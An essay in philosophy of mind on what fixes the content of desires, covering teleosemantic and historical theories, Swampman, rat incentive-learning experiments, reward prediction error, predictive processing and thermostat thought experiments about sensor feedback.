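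A definition of derived functions has three parts. Let *m* be a mechanism that produces an item *m\**. Then *m\** has the derived function of bringing about an effect F₂ if and only if

1. *m* has the functions of bringing about F₁, here the production of an item such as *m\**, and F₂;
2. *m* brings about F₂ by first bringing about F₁; and
3. *m* produced *m\** in roughly the way that such mechanisms normally do.

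Garson objects that this method is limited. A bee can use a new dance to indicate a new location, but only by changing the parts of a fixed code, so it could not use a dance to represent communism, for example. Roloff replies that this limit is specific to bees, whose code is only about nectar. A mechanism for forming human concepts might have the function of producing concepts of whatever a person has just encountered, which could be almost anything.

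To extend this reply to Leila's yacht, one would need a mechanism for forming desires and an account of its relational function. That function can't be described as producing desires *for* things that promise some benefit, because "for" is the word that needs explaining. Perhaps the function is to produce states that lead people to acquire whatever they have seen others enjoy. If Leila has watched her neighbours enjoying their yacht, her new state then has the derived function of leading her to acquire one. But the mechanism presumably evolved because acquiring such things brought people pleasure or status, and these effects, like the acquisition itself, lie beyond the production of the desire. So a derived function can give a new desire a content, but the indeterminacy objection applies to new desires as much as to old ones.

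Whyte's conditions don't depend on a desire's history, so they can apply on the first day of a new craving. This helps with simple cravings, such as one for a flavour that a chemist has just invented, but it helps less with Leila's desire for a yacht. Hiring one for a week might end her desire and leave her keen to hire another, even though she wanted to own one.

### A man with no past

Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, an exact physical duplicate of himself created by accident when lightning strikes a swamp. Swampman has no ancestors, he has never learned anything, and nobody designed him. But his feedback works, so if he is thirsty, he will drink, stop, and go back to the same tap next time. Whyte's conditions depend only on what would happen if he got water, so by those conditions he wants water from his first moment. On standard teleosemantic theories, his thirst has no function and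 therefore isn't a desire for anything.

Most people find it hard to believe that Swampman wants nothing. Millikan and Neander reply that this intuition is mistaken. In 1700, people could imagine water that wasn't H₂O, but they were not imagining a real possibility, because water is H₂O whether or not anyone knows it. Similarly, a desire's content may depend on a history that nobody can see by looking at the person. Papineau instead replies that teleosemantics is about what content is in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen. Peter Schulte objects that a theory can't both reduce content to selection and allow that there could be content without selection.

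Dretske tried to weaken the intuition by imagining that a whirlwind assembles a duplicate of his Toyota Tercel. The duplicate has a dial where the fuel gauge should be, but the dial isn't *for* showing how much petrol is in the tank. Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, describes a more troubling case, in which a man has a heart attack and a duplicate appears beside him, clutching his chest. On a historical theory, nothing is wrong with the duplicate, because his "heart" isn't for pumping blood. One might accept that his heart has no function, but it is much harder to accept that his desire has none, since he seems to want the pain to stop as badly as the original does.

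*Teleosemantics and Swampman* defends a compromise on which Swampman has desires, because some of his states play the same causal role as ours, but these desires lack the kind of content that would make them fulfilled or unfulfilled. His brain happens to mirror the world around him, so we can assign "pragmatic" contents to his states and use them to explain what he does. If Davidson travelled to a planet slightly different from Earth, we could say which of his judgements there were false. No fact would settle this for Swampman, because nothing links him to Earth more than to the other planet. This argument is more convincing for beliefs about particular people and places than for thirst, because on either planet some drinks will end his thirst and lead him to seek them again, and others won't.

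Lalor thinks Swampman starts with no contents but acquires them very quickly. Suppose he appears with his hand already moving to shoo a fly. At that instant his movement isn't about anything. If there is a fly, his eyes follow it and his hand keeps going, and within moments his states are about the fly, because his contact with it now helps to explain why they persist. If something moved him from planet to planet before he could finish looking at anything, he would never acquire any contents. The theory of functions that Garson and Papineau defend seems to have a similar result. Once a drink of water has strengthened some of Swampman's connections at the expense of others, the strengthened connections have a history of selection. Millikan and Neander disagree, because they think real learning needs abilities that only evolution can supply.

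A more general objection is that a theory of content shouldn't appeal to a population's history. Rama (2024), in *The Phylogeny Fallacy and Teleosemantics*, argues that natural selection explains how populations change, but a theory of the mind must explain what present facts about an individual give its states content. If one frog catches flies and another keeps missing, we have to look for a present difference between them. A selection theorist can agree that such a difference explains why the second frog misses, and add that history explains why missing counts as a failure.

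Some philosophers define functions without appealing to history. Bence Nanay holds that a trait has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's fitness. Swampman's thirst would then have a function as soon as he appeared, since drinking would help keep him alive. But critics doubt whether theories of this kind can account for malfunction, and the same doubt applies to feedback accounts. If Swampman had appeared with a brain that made him thirsty for seawater, Whyte's conditions would imply that he wanted seawater, and nothing in his past or anyone else's would make that a malfunction.

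### When the feedback changes

A head injury could produce such a fault in someone who does have a past. Leila has always enjoyed cherries. After the injury, eating cherries no longer ends her craving or strengthens the habits that lead her to them, though eating chalk would do both. She hasn't tried chalk and doesn't know this. She goes to the stall, eats her cherries and comes home puzzled.

Whyte's conditions imply that she has wanted chalk since the injury. Russell would probably agree and say that she was mistaken about her own desire, as his jilted traveller was. But nothing about chalk explains why she goes to the stall. On a historical theory, she still wants cherries, but her brain no longer responds to them properly. That seems a better description of her first week.

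A year later, she has discovered chalk and keeps a box of it by her bed. It is now hard to maintain that she wants cherries. A historical theory can accommodate this change if it counts learning and gives more weight to recent selection. Giving more weight to recent selection also explains why penguins' flippers no longer have the function of flight. But defenders of the theory must then specify how recent the selection has to be, and there is probably no precise answer. Cameron Buckner instead looks to the direction in which an agent's own corrections are taking it.

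Drugs also change the feedback, by acting on the mechanisms through which people learn what is worth repeating. A smoker's craving for cigarettes is learned, so on Garson and Papineau's theory it can have the function of getting him cigarettes, because getting them strengthened it. It is harder to give the craving a derived function, because if nicotine has hijacked the learning mechanism, one may doubt that the mechanism produced the craving in the normal way, as the third condition requires. Roloff argues, against Garson and Papineau, that a hijacked mechanism can still give its products derived functions. Any theory should somehow reach this result, since an addict's desire for a drug is among the clearest examples of desire.

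A smoker's history doesn't show whether he wants cigarettes or just nicotine, because he has always had the two together. A nicotine patch can separate them. If he puts one on and still reaches for the packet, he wanted more than the nicotine.

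## When experience corrects the desire itself

Selection theories explain a desire by how it became established, so a selection theorist explaining how Leila came to want chalk has to decide how much of her recent past counts. It might be better to look at what happens to the desire later. If experience corrects people's desires, as it corrects their beliefs, perhaps a desire is for whatever the corrections are leading to.

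### Content as where learning is heading

Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, defends a theory of this kind for representations of how things are. He starts from a problem for Dretske, who held that a brain state represents cherries if learning gave it control over behaviour because it indicated cherries. If "indicated" means that the state occurred only when there were cherries, almost no state qualifies, because learners make mistakes throughout their training. If a looser correlation is enough, a state counts as representing too many things. For example, the state that controls a bird's pecking may correlate, to different degrees, with houseflies, flies, prey, and small dark moving specks, all of which are signs of food.

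Buckner's solution uses a model on which the brain predicts its next input, compares the prediction with what it gets, and changes its representations to make similar errors less likely. On his account, a representation N has the content F⁺ in an environment E if and only if properly functioning error-correction learning makes it systematically likely that revisions to N, if any, will make N a better indicator of F⁺ in E.

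When Buckner's three-year-old daughter saw her first tiger, she said, "Look at the big kitty!" She had never been any better at telling cats from tigers, so nothing in her past shows that her representation was only about cats. But once she learned of her mistake, she would very probably start to notice differences she had overlooked. On the forward-looking theory, her representation was therefore already about cats, and she was wrong about the tiger.

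Buckner argues that the definition is not circular, because the learner never compares a representation with the final content that its errors are supposed to determine. Someone who takes a plastic decoy for a duck expects quacking and feathers, doesn't get them, and has to change something. Simpler mechanisms have already given her representations of quacking and feathers their contents. A revision prompted by an error can still be wrong, but a bad revision leads to more errors, so it tends not to last.

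A frog that will keep snapping at pellets no matter what happens has no representations with content of this kind. An animal can represent a difference between things it can't yet tell apart, but only if it could learn to tell them apart.

Whyte couldn't say which improvements in Leila's perception were relevant without mentioning what she wants. Buckner's theory helps with this problem. On his theory, the relevant improvements are those that her own failed predictions would bring about. Leila expects cherries to do her good. If imitations don't, she may eventually look for a way to tell them from real cherries, and finding one would make her representation a better indicator of the real ones. If she could never learn to tell the difference, the representation would cover both.

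Revision can also provide evidence of content. Ravens are more careful when they hide food in front of a competitor, but they might be responding to the direction of the other bird's gaze without representing that it can see them. Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner trained ravens to look through a peephole and steal food that an experimenter had hidden. The ravens then hid food near an open peephole while a loudspeaker played the sounds of another raven. They guarded it as if another raven were watching, although there was no gaze to follow. This suggests that they had represented seeing all along, though some sceptics remain.

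### How could a desire be mistaken?

Desires have no obvious equivalent of a failed prediction. If Leila finds the stall closed, she was wrong about its opening hours. If she drops the bag on the way home, her action has failed. If the cherries are sourer than she expected, she was wrong about the cherries. None of these errors is a reason to think she was mistaken in wanting cherries.

To find an error in the desire, we need a case in which her action succeeds and her beliefs about the cherries are true. Suppose they taste exactly as she remembers, but she no longer likes them. A signal that registered this would have to measure how good the outcome was for her, not whether it occurred. *Desire's Own Reasons* proposes subjective satisfaction as the standard, but we also need a mechanism that could apply it. Research on animal learning offers two candidates.

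### Tasting it in a new state

*Incentive learning* is learning how much an outcome is worth by experiencing it. Hungry rats in Balleine's experiments learned this way that a food was worth working for, and similar results hold for thirst.

Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992), in *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, ran the same experiment twice, with 16 rats and a different flavoured drink each time. For six days, the rats alternated between unlimited water and 22.5 hours without any. Half tasted the drink on days when they were thirsty, and half on days when they were not. While thirsty, all the rats then learned to press a lever for the drink. After the last training session, the experimenters gave half of each group unlimited water. The next day they let every rat press the lever for 30 minutes without delivering any drink, so the rats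 could not learn anything new about its taste.

| State when tasting before training | State during the test | Lever presses, compared with last training session |
|---|---|---|
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 40% |
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | 107% |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | 66% |
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% |

Only the first group pressed reliably less than the others. The group that pressed at 107 per cent did not differ reliably from the thirsty rats. When the lever began to deliver the drink again, both groups that weren't thirsty pressed less, relative to their training, than the thirsty ones did. So the drink was worth less to them, but half of them had not had a chance to find this out.

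In a further experiment, 24 rats learned to press a lever for one drink and pull a chain for another. They had tasted one drink while thirsty and the other while not thirsty. When Lopez and colleagues tested the rats without thirst, the rats did less of the action that had earned the drink they had tasted while not thirsty. Tasting had changed the value of that one drink, and the rats knew which action produced it.

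Illness can have a similar effect. In experiments that Balleine and Dickinson published in 1991, thirsty rats pressed a lever for sugar water in a single session and then received an injection that made them ill. They later pressed less only if they had tasted the sugar water again after the illness and found it unpleasant.

Robert Rescorla, however, found that rats did less of an action whose outcome he had paired with illness, even though they had not tasted it again. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) suspected that this was because the action was so close to the reward. In the earlier experiments, the rats had to press the lever and then push open a panel to reach the drink, but Rescorla's apparatus had no panel. They therefore trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence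 for sugar water. Eight rats received an injection that made them ill immediately afterwards, and eight received it six hours later, too late to connect the illness with the drink. The next day, the first eight performed the final action less than the others did, but the initial action just as often. In a second experiment, all 16 rats fell ill straight after training. Half of them then tasted the sugar water again, with the levers and chains removed, while the other half had plain water. The rats given sugar water performed the initial action less than the others did, but both groups performed the final action about equally often.

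One explanation is that the final action depends partly on *Pavlovian* learning, in which a cue comes to excite an animal because it has accompanied a reward. According to *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, a change in hunger or thirst directly affects Pavlovian responses but not lever-pressing. This may also explain the experiment in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*. Rats had seen a stick pop out with a spray of salt water. After injections that made them feel severely short of salt, they ran to the stick and gnawed it, though they had never tasted salt in that state.

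Incentive learning comes closest here to correcting a desire, because a rat gets exactly what it worked for and then works less for it. But it changes how much the rat wants the drink, not which drink it wants. The two-drink experiment worked only because the rats could already connect each action with the drink it produced. A disappointing taste can lower a drink's value as a goal only if the drink was already the goal.

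The results are evidence about the content of the rats' desire, though not because experience corrected it. The rats that went on pressing can't have been trying to relieve their thirst, because plenty of water had already removed it and their behaviour did not change. They seem to have wanted the drink itself.

This inference assumes that the lever-pressing wasn't just a habit. After enough training, rats may keep pressing even after learning that the food is no longer any good to them. *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* found that the effect of tasting food in a new state depends on how much training the rats have had. The rats in the two-drink experiment had not reached that point, since tasting a drink changed what they did to get it.

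### Better or worse than expected

The other candidate is *reward prediction error*, the difference between the reward a learner gets and the reward it expected. In its standard form,

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

V(s) is the learner's estimate of the total reward still to come from its present situation, s. The learner receives a reward, r, as it moves to a new situation, s′. γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A negative error, δ, means things turned out worse than expected. The learner adjusts its estimate by a fraction α of the error, so the new V(s) is the old one plus αδ.

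Suppose γ is 0.9 and α is 0.5. Leila's estimate is 9 at the stall and 10 when holding a bag of cherries. Buying the cherries brings no reward in itself, so δ = 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0, and everything is as expected. Then she eats them and gets a reward of only 4, with nothing further to come. Now δ = 4 + 0 − 10 = −6, and her estimate for holding a bag of cherries falls to 7. The next time she buys some, δ = 0 + 0.9 × 7 − 9 = −2.7, so the earlier disappointment lowers her estimate for the stall from 9 to 7.65 before she eats another cherry.

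An error of −6 doesn't show that Leila's desire was mistaken. The same error could have come from a cold, a bad batch of cherries, or the stallholder giving her plums. More importantly, V is a forecast, and a negative error shows only that the forecast was too high. The formula treats r as given, so no value of δ could show that Leila was getting rewards from the wrong things. We could identify her desire with V, which can be mistaken but is hard to distinguish from a belief about future rewards. Whatever produces r is more like a desire, but δ can't correct it.

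This simple form of learning also doesn't explain what the rats did, because it changes the learner's estimate only for situations it has been through. The rats that tasted sugar water again after their illness did so with the levers and chains removed. Their behaviour then changed before either action had led to a drink they disliked, so they must have used what they knew about the results of their actions.

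The two candidates also seem to depend differently on dopamine. Many neuroscientists think that dopamine neurons signal something like δ. In *Differential dependence of Pavlovian incentive motivation and instrumental incentive learning processes*, Wassum, Ostlund and colleagues (2011) gave rats a drug that blocks dopamine receptors. A cue that had accompanied a reward no longer made the rats work harder, but incentive learning did not depend on dopamine in the same way.

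In the example, Leila's reward was how much she enjoyed the cherries, but reward and enjoyment can occur separately. Kent Berridge distinguishes *wanting*, the pull that a reward or its cues exert on behaviour, from *liking*, the pleasure of having it. Researchers measure a rat's liking by the movements of its mouth and tongue when it tastes something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Berridge and Robinson's evidence that rats without a working reward system can still take pleasure in tastes, although such rats stop seeking food. In addiction, by contrast, the craving for a drug can grow while the pleasure fades.

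Lopez and colleagues suggest that animals may learn the value of a reward from how much they like it. Hunger makes rats react more positively to nutritious drinks, so tasting one while hungry could raise its value. The researchers had no direct evidence that thirst does the same. If they are right, an addict no longer learns from failing to enjoy the drug. He takes it, doesn't enjoy it, and craves it again the next day. A theory on which he desires whatever he would still want if disappointment corrected his desires would wrongly imply that he doesn't really want the drug.

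### What the reward theory leaves open

Reward might explain what makes a state a desire, even if it doesn't correct desires. Schroeder, who later developed his theory with Nomy Arpaly, thinks that reward-based learning is what desires essentially are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the definition:

To desire *p* is to use representations of *p* to drive reward-based learning.

On this theory, Leila wants to be eating cherries if representing that she is eating them tends to produce a signal that strengthens whatever she has just been doing. If the representation had no such effect, she could still believe that she was eating cherries, but she wouldn't want to be. The theory also allows for desires that action can't serve, such as the desire that a committee decide in one's favour regardless of what one does. Even a creature that could neither move nor feel could have desires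 if it could represent things and learn from reward.

Schroeder's case for the theory is partly empirical. He argues that the brain's reward system is the common cause of the effects we associate with desire, including action, pleasure and some kinds of attention. This makes learning from reward a good candidate for what these effects have in common, though most people don't have it in mind when they talk about wanting something.

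The theory gives the right answers in several test cases. Imitation cherries produce the signal because Leila represents them as real, so her desire is for real cherries, and she hasn't got what she wanted. When someone slips cherries into her bag, her reward system doesn't respond because she doesn't represent them as being there, but her desire is still for cherries in her bag. The letter from the cemetery is rewarding because it leads her to represent a tree on her grave, which is what she wants.

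But the theory gives these answers only because it starts with a representation that already has content. The two women both say that they want real cherries, but one wants only the taste. Schroeder and Arpaly can say that learning is driven by a representation of real cherries in one woman and by a representation of the taste in the other, but they need another theory to explain why each woman's brain state represents what it does. Dretske's formula avoids this problem, but only by giving up the distinction between real cherries and imitations.

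Buckner's theory could supply what is missing by explaining why Leila's representation is about cherries, while the reward theory would explain why this representation amounts to a desire. Failed predictions would then make her better at recognising cherries without changing what she wants. Disappointment would weaken the connection between cherries and reward until she no longer wanted them. This combination seems more promising than applying Buckner's theory directly to desires, but it gives disappointment no role in determining what a desire is for.

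### Desires as predictions

Some theorists of *predictive processing* hold that two kinds of learning are unnecessary, because desires are themselves predictions. On this view, the brain constantly works to reduce the difference between the sensory input it predicts and the input it receives, either by changing the prediction or by acting. To raise an arm, for example, the brain predicts the sensations of a raised arm, and reflexes then move the arm until the prediction is true.

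Andy Clark extends this to desires in general. If Leila wants to taste cherries, her brain predicts that she is tasting them. It gives this prediction so much weight, or "precision", that the prediction error leads her to find some cherries instead of giving up the prediction. If Clark is right, a theory of the content of predictions is also a theory of the content of desires.

Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, discuss an objection by Colin Klein. Suppose the prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water" moves someone to drink. She has to keep that prediction through long periods of being thirsty and not drinking, or it would never move her to do anything. But she has to give it up when she learns that the water is contaminated. The prediction could have built-in exceptions, but she would need endlessly many. If she has desires as well as beliefs,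 she can simply stop wanting tap water without changing her other beliefs.

The proposal has an even bigger problem as a theory of content. If the prediction is never revised, there are no revisions to show what it is about. If ordinary evidence can revise it, the revisions lead towards whatever usually happens to the agent. If Leila went without cherries for long enough, her revisions would lead towards predicting a life without them, and by Buckner's test she would want that life.

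Junker and colleagues argue that a newer version of predictive processing avoids Klein's objection by bringing desires back. Its agent chooses between plans by comparing each plan's expected results with a separate set of preferred outcomes and considering how much it would learn. They imagine an agent that prefers seeing red but finds only blue wherever it goes. It learns to expect blue but still prefers red. This is how someone with separate beliefs and desires would behave, even if the mathematics describes both as probabilities.

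Sajid and colleagues proposed in 2021 that agents learn preferences the same way they learn beliefs, from what they observe most often. Junker and colleagues illustrate this with a visitor to an Italian village who orders at random from the menu of its only restaurant. He happens to have spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, concludes that he must enjoy spaghetti, and eats it happily for the rest of his life. Similarly, in Sajid and colleagues' own simulations, an agent that met obstacles more often than its goal learned to seek out the obstacles.

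If agents learn preferences the same way they learn beliefs, they end up preferring what they expect. So they seem to need another way to learn preferences, such as finding out which dishes taste good. This is much like incentive learning, which can change how much a diner wants spaghetti but doesn't explain what makes his desire a desire for spaghetti.

### Replaced or revealed?

After the disappointing cherries, Leila buys plums and enjoys them so much that she buys them every week. Experience has replaced one desire with another, since she clearly didn't want plums all along. A forward-looking theory of desire needs to distinguish this change from discovering what someone already wanted.

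Buckner recognises a similar distinction for representations of how things are. If the most likely revisions to his daughter's representation of cats make it better at picking out cats, they reveal the content it already had. An unlikely series of revisions that turned it into a representation of tigers would change its content. One could likewise count Leila's switch to plums as a replacement of her desire, because it was an unlikely accident.

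But a predictable change can also replace one desire with another. A six-year-old who begs for candyfloss will very probably come to prefer something less sweet as she grows up, such as dark chocolate. She did not want dark chocolate when she was six. Buckner's daughter, once she can tell cats from tigers, can recognize that she was wrong about the tiger, but the girl who wanted candyfloss has no mistake to recognize, since she got what she wanted and enjoyed it.

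Perhaps, then, we should count only the corrections that a person would accept as showing what she had meant. Buckner mentions Angela Mendelovici's theory that what someone takes a thought to mean depends on how she would spell it out after considering the alternatives. Something like this would work for Leila, who would say at once that she had meant real cherries, not imitations. But it relies on further thoughts whose contents also need explaining, and it is no help with rats. People also misremember what they wanted. The jilted traveller, for example, might sincerely say that he had only ever wanted to see the East.

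A better reply is that disappointment reveals a desire behind the one that failed. Perhaps Leila wanted a treat and believed that cherries would be one. We can test this by asking what she would have done if someone had told her on the way to the stall that she wouldn't enjoy the cherries. If she would have bought plums instead, she probably wanted a treat all along, but if she would have bought the cherries anyway, she probably wanted them for their own sake. The test isn't conclusive, because the news might itself have put her off cherries. But if it does show that she wanted a treat, eating the cherries has corrected her belief that they would be one, and her desire for a treat is unchanged.

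Discovery seems most plausible when a desire has no obvious object. Leila stands at the fridge wanting something, but she can't say what. Yoghurt doesn't satisfy her and an olive does, so she decides that she must have wanted something salty. She may well be right, but the experience hasn't corrected her craving. The craving continued after the yoghurt and ended with the olive, and she learned about it from that, which is how Russell thought we learn about all our desires. If cheese would have ended it just as well, she hasn't even learned that she wanted an olive.

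## Why feedback might reach the world or stop at the senses

Either cheese or olives would have ended Leila's craving, because both are salty and her craving responded only to the taste. Feedback accounts face this problem in general, because the results of an agent's actions can affect her later behaviour only through signals, and very different things can cause the same signal.

### What the signals leave together

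Let *f*(*w*) be the whole course of feedback signals an agent would get if outcome *w* occurred. Two outcomes belong to the same group if *f*(*w*₁) = *f*(*w*₂). Outcomes in the same group end the same desires, strengthen the same habits, and lead to the same corrections and disappointments. A test that relies only on these effects can't distinguish outcomes within a group, so feedback alone can determine only which groups of outcomes a desire is for.

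We can sort the things Leila might put in her mouth by whether they taste of cherry, whether they nourish her, and whether they are cherries. This gives eight kinds, some of them strange.

| Tastes of cherry? | Nourishes her? | Cherries | Other things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A ripe cherry | An imitation with added sugar |
| Yes | No | A cherry treated so that she can't digest it | Cherry-flavoured gum |
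| No | Yes | A cherry that has lost its flavour | A slice of bread |
| No | No | A flavourless cherry that she can't digest | A pebble |

If taste is the only signal, the top two rows form one group of four kinds and the bottom two rows form another. If her body also registers nourishment, each row is a group of two. But every row contains a cherry and something else, so neither signal separates cherries from the rest.

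Sharper senses would split the groups further, but they wouldn't show which groups Leila wants. With two groups, feedback could pick out 2² = 4 combinations, counting "all of them" and "none of them". With four groups there are 2⁴ = 16, and if she could tell all eight kinds apart there would be 2⁸ = 256. "Anything that is a cherry" is one of the 256 but isn't among the 4 or the 16, so better discrimination makes this content available, along with 239 others that weren't available with four groups. On a feedback account, her reactions to the differences she can detect determine which of these contents her desire has. She may detect a difference and not care about it, as a printer who can tell two shades of white paper apart may be happy to use either.

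Even if the senses were perfect and every outcome had its own signal, the outcome and the signal would always occur together, so feedback would fit a desire for either one equally well. Philosophers of perception call this the *distality problem*. Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, distinguishes it from the question of which property of an outer object a state represents. The distality problem is about distance, such as whether Leila wants cherries or a taste, while the other question is about things at the same distance, such as whether she wants cherries or anything just like them. Answering one may not help answer the other.

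### Three degrees too high

Suppose someone sets a thermostat to 20°C, but its sensor reads 3 degrees high. The room settles near 17 while the reading stays near 20. (A simple loop settles slightly below its target, but we can ignore that here.) There are at least three ways to describe the thermostat's goal:

- The goal is a reading of 20, and the thermostat achieves it.
- The goal is a room at 20°C, and the thermostat misses it by 3 degrees.
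- The goal is a room at 17°C. The thermostat achieves it, and the number on the dial is a misprint.

The third description sounds perverse only because we know what dials are for. The sensor turns a room temperature of 17 into a voltage, the heating responds to that voltage, and nothing in the loop marks it as wrong. When we say the sensor reads *high*, we are comparing it with what somebody wanted it to do.

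We might try to find the goal by disturbing the loop. If we open a window, the heater works harder and keeps both the room and the reading nearly where they were. If we put a candle next to the sensor and warm the sensor by another 5 degrees, the room cools to about 12 and the reading returns to 20. This doesn't establish that the goal was the reading, because a device whose goal was a warm room would do the same if it had no other way of measuring the temperature.

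The candle *spoofs* the thermostat, meaning that it produces the signal without the state of the world that usually causes it. An agent that gets its reward signal directly in a similar way is said to be *wireheading*. Both words suggest that something has gone wrong, but that is true only if the goal was something beyond the signal. If the thermostat's goal was the reading, the candle helped achieve it. So we have to know what a desire refers to before we can say that anyone has spoofed it.

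### Settling for the signal

It is easy to accept that sensory inclinations are desires for signals, since they are for experiences anyway. It is harder to accept this of all desires. Suppose Leila's friend is seriously ill, and someone offers her a drug that will convince her for the rest of her life that he has recovered. If she wanted only the signals of his recovery, the drug would give her everything she wanted, yet most people in her position would refuse it.

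A defender could reply that she is avoiding another signal, the unpleasant thought that she is about to deceive herself. But the drug would remove that thought along with the others. If she cared only about signals, it would be strange for a moment's unpleasantness to outweigh years of pleasant ones.

Moving the content inwards doesn't make it definite, either, because the distality problem comes up again inside the head. When Leila eats a cherry, chemicals reach her tongue, receptors respond, nerves fire and brain cells change their activity. Feedback that fits a desire for the taste also fits a desire for any of these events that reliably accompany it.

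### What history can add

On standard historical theories, Davidson can want water while Swampman, his exact duplicate, wants nothing. Two identical thermostats that both keep rooms at 17°C could likewise have different goals. One comes from a factory that meant it to keep rooms at 20°C but gave it a faulty sensor. The other comes from a maker who wanted rooms at 17°C but had only the wrong dials left in stock. The first seems to miss its goal and the second to achieve it. But this difference depends on what the makers wanted, so it can't help explain how anything comes to want something in the first place.

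For animals, natural selection takes the place of the makers. Garson's main example is a group of cells in a toad's midbrain that fire when a worm passes. Selection favoured a mechanism that responded to worms, but it did so by detecting worm-shaped patterns on the retina, so its function seems to include responding to both. Karen Neander solves this by choosing the more distant cause if the nearer one carries information about it but not vice versa. On her account, the cells represent the worm because the pattern carries information about it.

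Peter Schulte objects that this rule can reach too far beyond the senses. He imagines insects that turn red when they eat potassium, and toads that evolved to catch red insects because toads need potassium. The colour carries information about the potassium, so Neander's rule implies that the toad's cells represent potassium. But she thinks perception represents only surface properties.

This objection is less serious for a theory of desire, because a desire can perhaps be for something invisible. Selection also gives a better reason to say that the toad desires the worm rather than the pattern on its retina. Toads that got the pattern without the worm went hungry. Since survival depends partly on whether an animal has eaten, natural selection can separate outcomes that the animal can't tell apart. But selection may not separate a worm from an equally nourishing substitute, and it also favoured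 the later effects of eating, such as having offspring.

Learning doesn't have the same advantage. Leila's visits to the stall became a habit because of signals such as the taste, and imitation cherries with the same taste and the same effects on her body would have strengthened the habit just as much. Learning through those signals therefore can't distinguish real cherries from such imitations. Leila may have eaten many real cherries and no imitations, but a theorist needs a reason to think this affects what she desires, since it made no difference to what she learned.

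### A second thermometer

Fred Dretske thought that an animal's state could be about a distant object if the object could produce the state by several routes. In an example Garson uses, a kangaroo rat can detect a rattlesnake by sight or by sound, and either puts it in the same state. Because the state is no more about the sight than the sound, it is about neither, and can instead be about the snake, which causes both.

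Dretske's appeal to learning new signs counters the proposal that the state is about "this sight or that sound", because it rules out any fixed list as the lasting content. Garson thinks Dretske should have gone further and denied that the list is the content even temporarily. He argues that the mechanism's function was always to respond to whatever signs the rat learns to use, not to that particular list.

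Schulte relies instead on *constancy mechanisms* in *Perceiving the World Outside* (2018). As a tennis ball flies towards you, its image on your retina grows, but the ball seems to stay the same size. The state that represents its size has many retinal causes. Schulte takes the state's content to be the size of the ball because that is its most natural normal cause, meaning the one that requires the shortest list of alternatives. Garson finds this preference for short lists ad hoc and considers constancy mechanisms a special case of Dretske's idea. Schulte defends them in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content* (2022).

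Dretske and Schulte give a reason to describe a group by what is out in the world rather than by a list of signals, but neither solution splits up the groups. A rubber snake with the right look, rattle and smell would have the same effect on the rat as a real one.

That reason is weaker for desires. Leila can learn any number of ways to find cherries, but suppose she keeps using a sign only if it leads to the taste. Then her learning shows that she isn't after the stall's green awning, but she could still be after the taste rather than the cherries. Dretske's way of ruling that out would work only if she could learn from several independent kinds of result, just as the rat has several signs of a snake.

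More channels would also allow an agent to detect some of its own errors, which Buckner's forward-looking theory requires. With one sensor, the thermostat has no way of registering that its reading is 3 degrees high. Suppose we add another. If *T* is the room temperature and *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the two sensors' errors, the readings are

*p*₁ = *T* + *b*₁ and *p*₂ = *T* + *b*₂,

so *p*₁ − *p*₂ = *b*₁ − *b*₂. The temperature has dropped out. If one sensor reads 20 and the other reads 17, at least one of them must be wrong, but the difference doesn't show which. If both read 3 degrees high, there is no difference to detect.

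The device might keep the average of the two readings at 20. If the first sensor is 3 degrees high and the second is accurate, the room will settle near 18.5, which is closer to 20 than before. But if the first sensor had been accurate and the second 3 degrees low, averaging would have made things worse. With many sensors whose errors are independent and as often high as low, averaging would usually work well, though it would not correct an error they all shared.

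### Dennett's thermostat

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, reaches a similar result from a different starting point. His strategy for predicting what something will do is to treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. For Dennett, to have beliefs and desires is just to be a system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in great detail. Saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is tells us nothing new about the lectern.

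The thermostat does a little better, though Dennett doubts that it has any concept of heat or of a boiler. He replaces these words with letters. The device can "believe" that A is too F or too G, and that it should do K to make A more F. The same mechanism, with different equipment attached, could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. If its state is about a particular boiler, that is only because someone connected the two.

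Dennett then imagines giving the device more connections to the world. It gets an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear so that they can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to work out that Winnipeg is probably cold in December. It chooses the fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. With each addition, the device becomes harder to use for anything except heating a room, so fewer interpretations of F and G fit what it does. In the end, the workable interpretation is unique in practice "but never in principle". Dennett can accept this because he thinks two interpretations may sometimes be equally good, with no further fact about which is right.

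We can put the richer device in the cold room, where its sensor reads 20 but the temperature is 17 and its eye shows people shivering. If it turns up the heat until they stop, its goal wasn't simply a reading of 20, but perhaps its goal is now people who don't shiver. A joker who shivered on purpose could make it turn up the heat whether its goal was a warm room or people who don't shiver. To tell these goals apart, we would have to see whether it stops heating once a good thermometer and several honest people indicate that the room is warm, even though the joker is still shivering. Most of Dennett's additions give the device new ways to find things out or to act, but they leave open whether shivering is evidence about whether its goal has been met or part of the goal itself.

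### Correcting the sensor

Unlike the simple thermostat, Leila can correct for an error in the temperature reading. Her seedlings need a room at 20°C, so when she learns that her thermostat reads 3 degrees high, she sets it to 23. The reading rises from 20 to 23 as the room warms from 17 to 20. If her goal had been a reading of 20, changing the setting would have been a mistake.

Her behaviour makes sense because she believes that the room's temperature causes the reading and that the sensor distorts it. This suggests that an agent's desires are about the outer world when we can't explain what she does without mentioning the causes of her signals. It also explains why she refuses the drug, which she knows would give her the signals without the recovery that should cause them.

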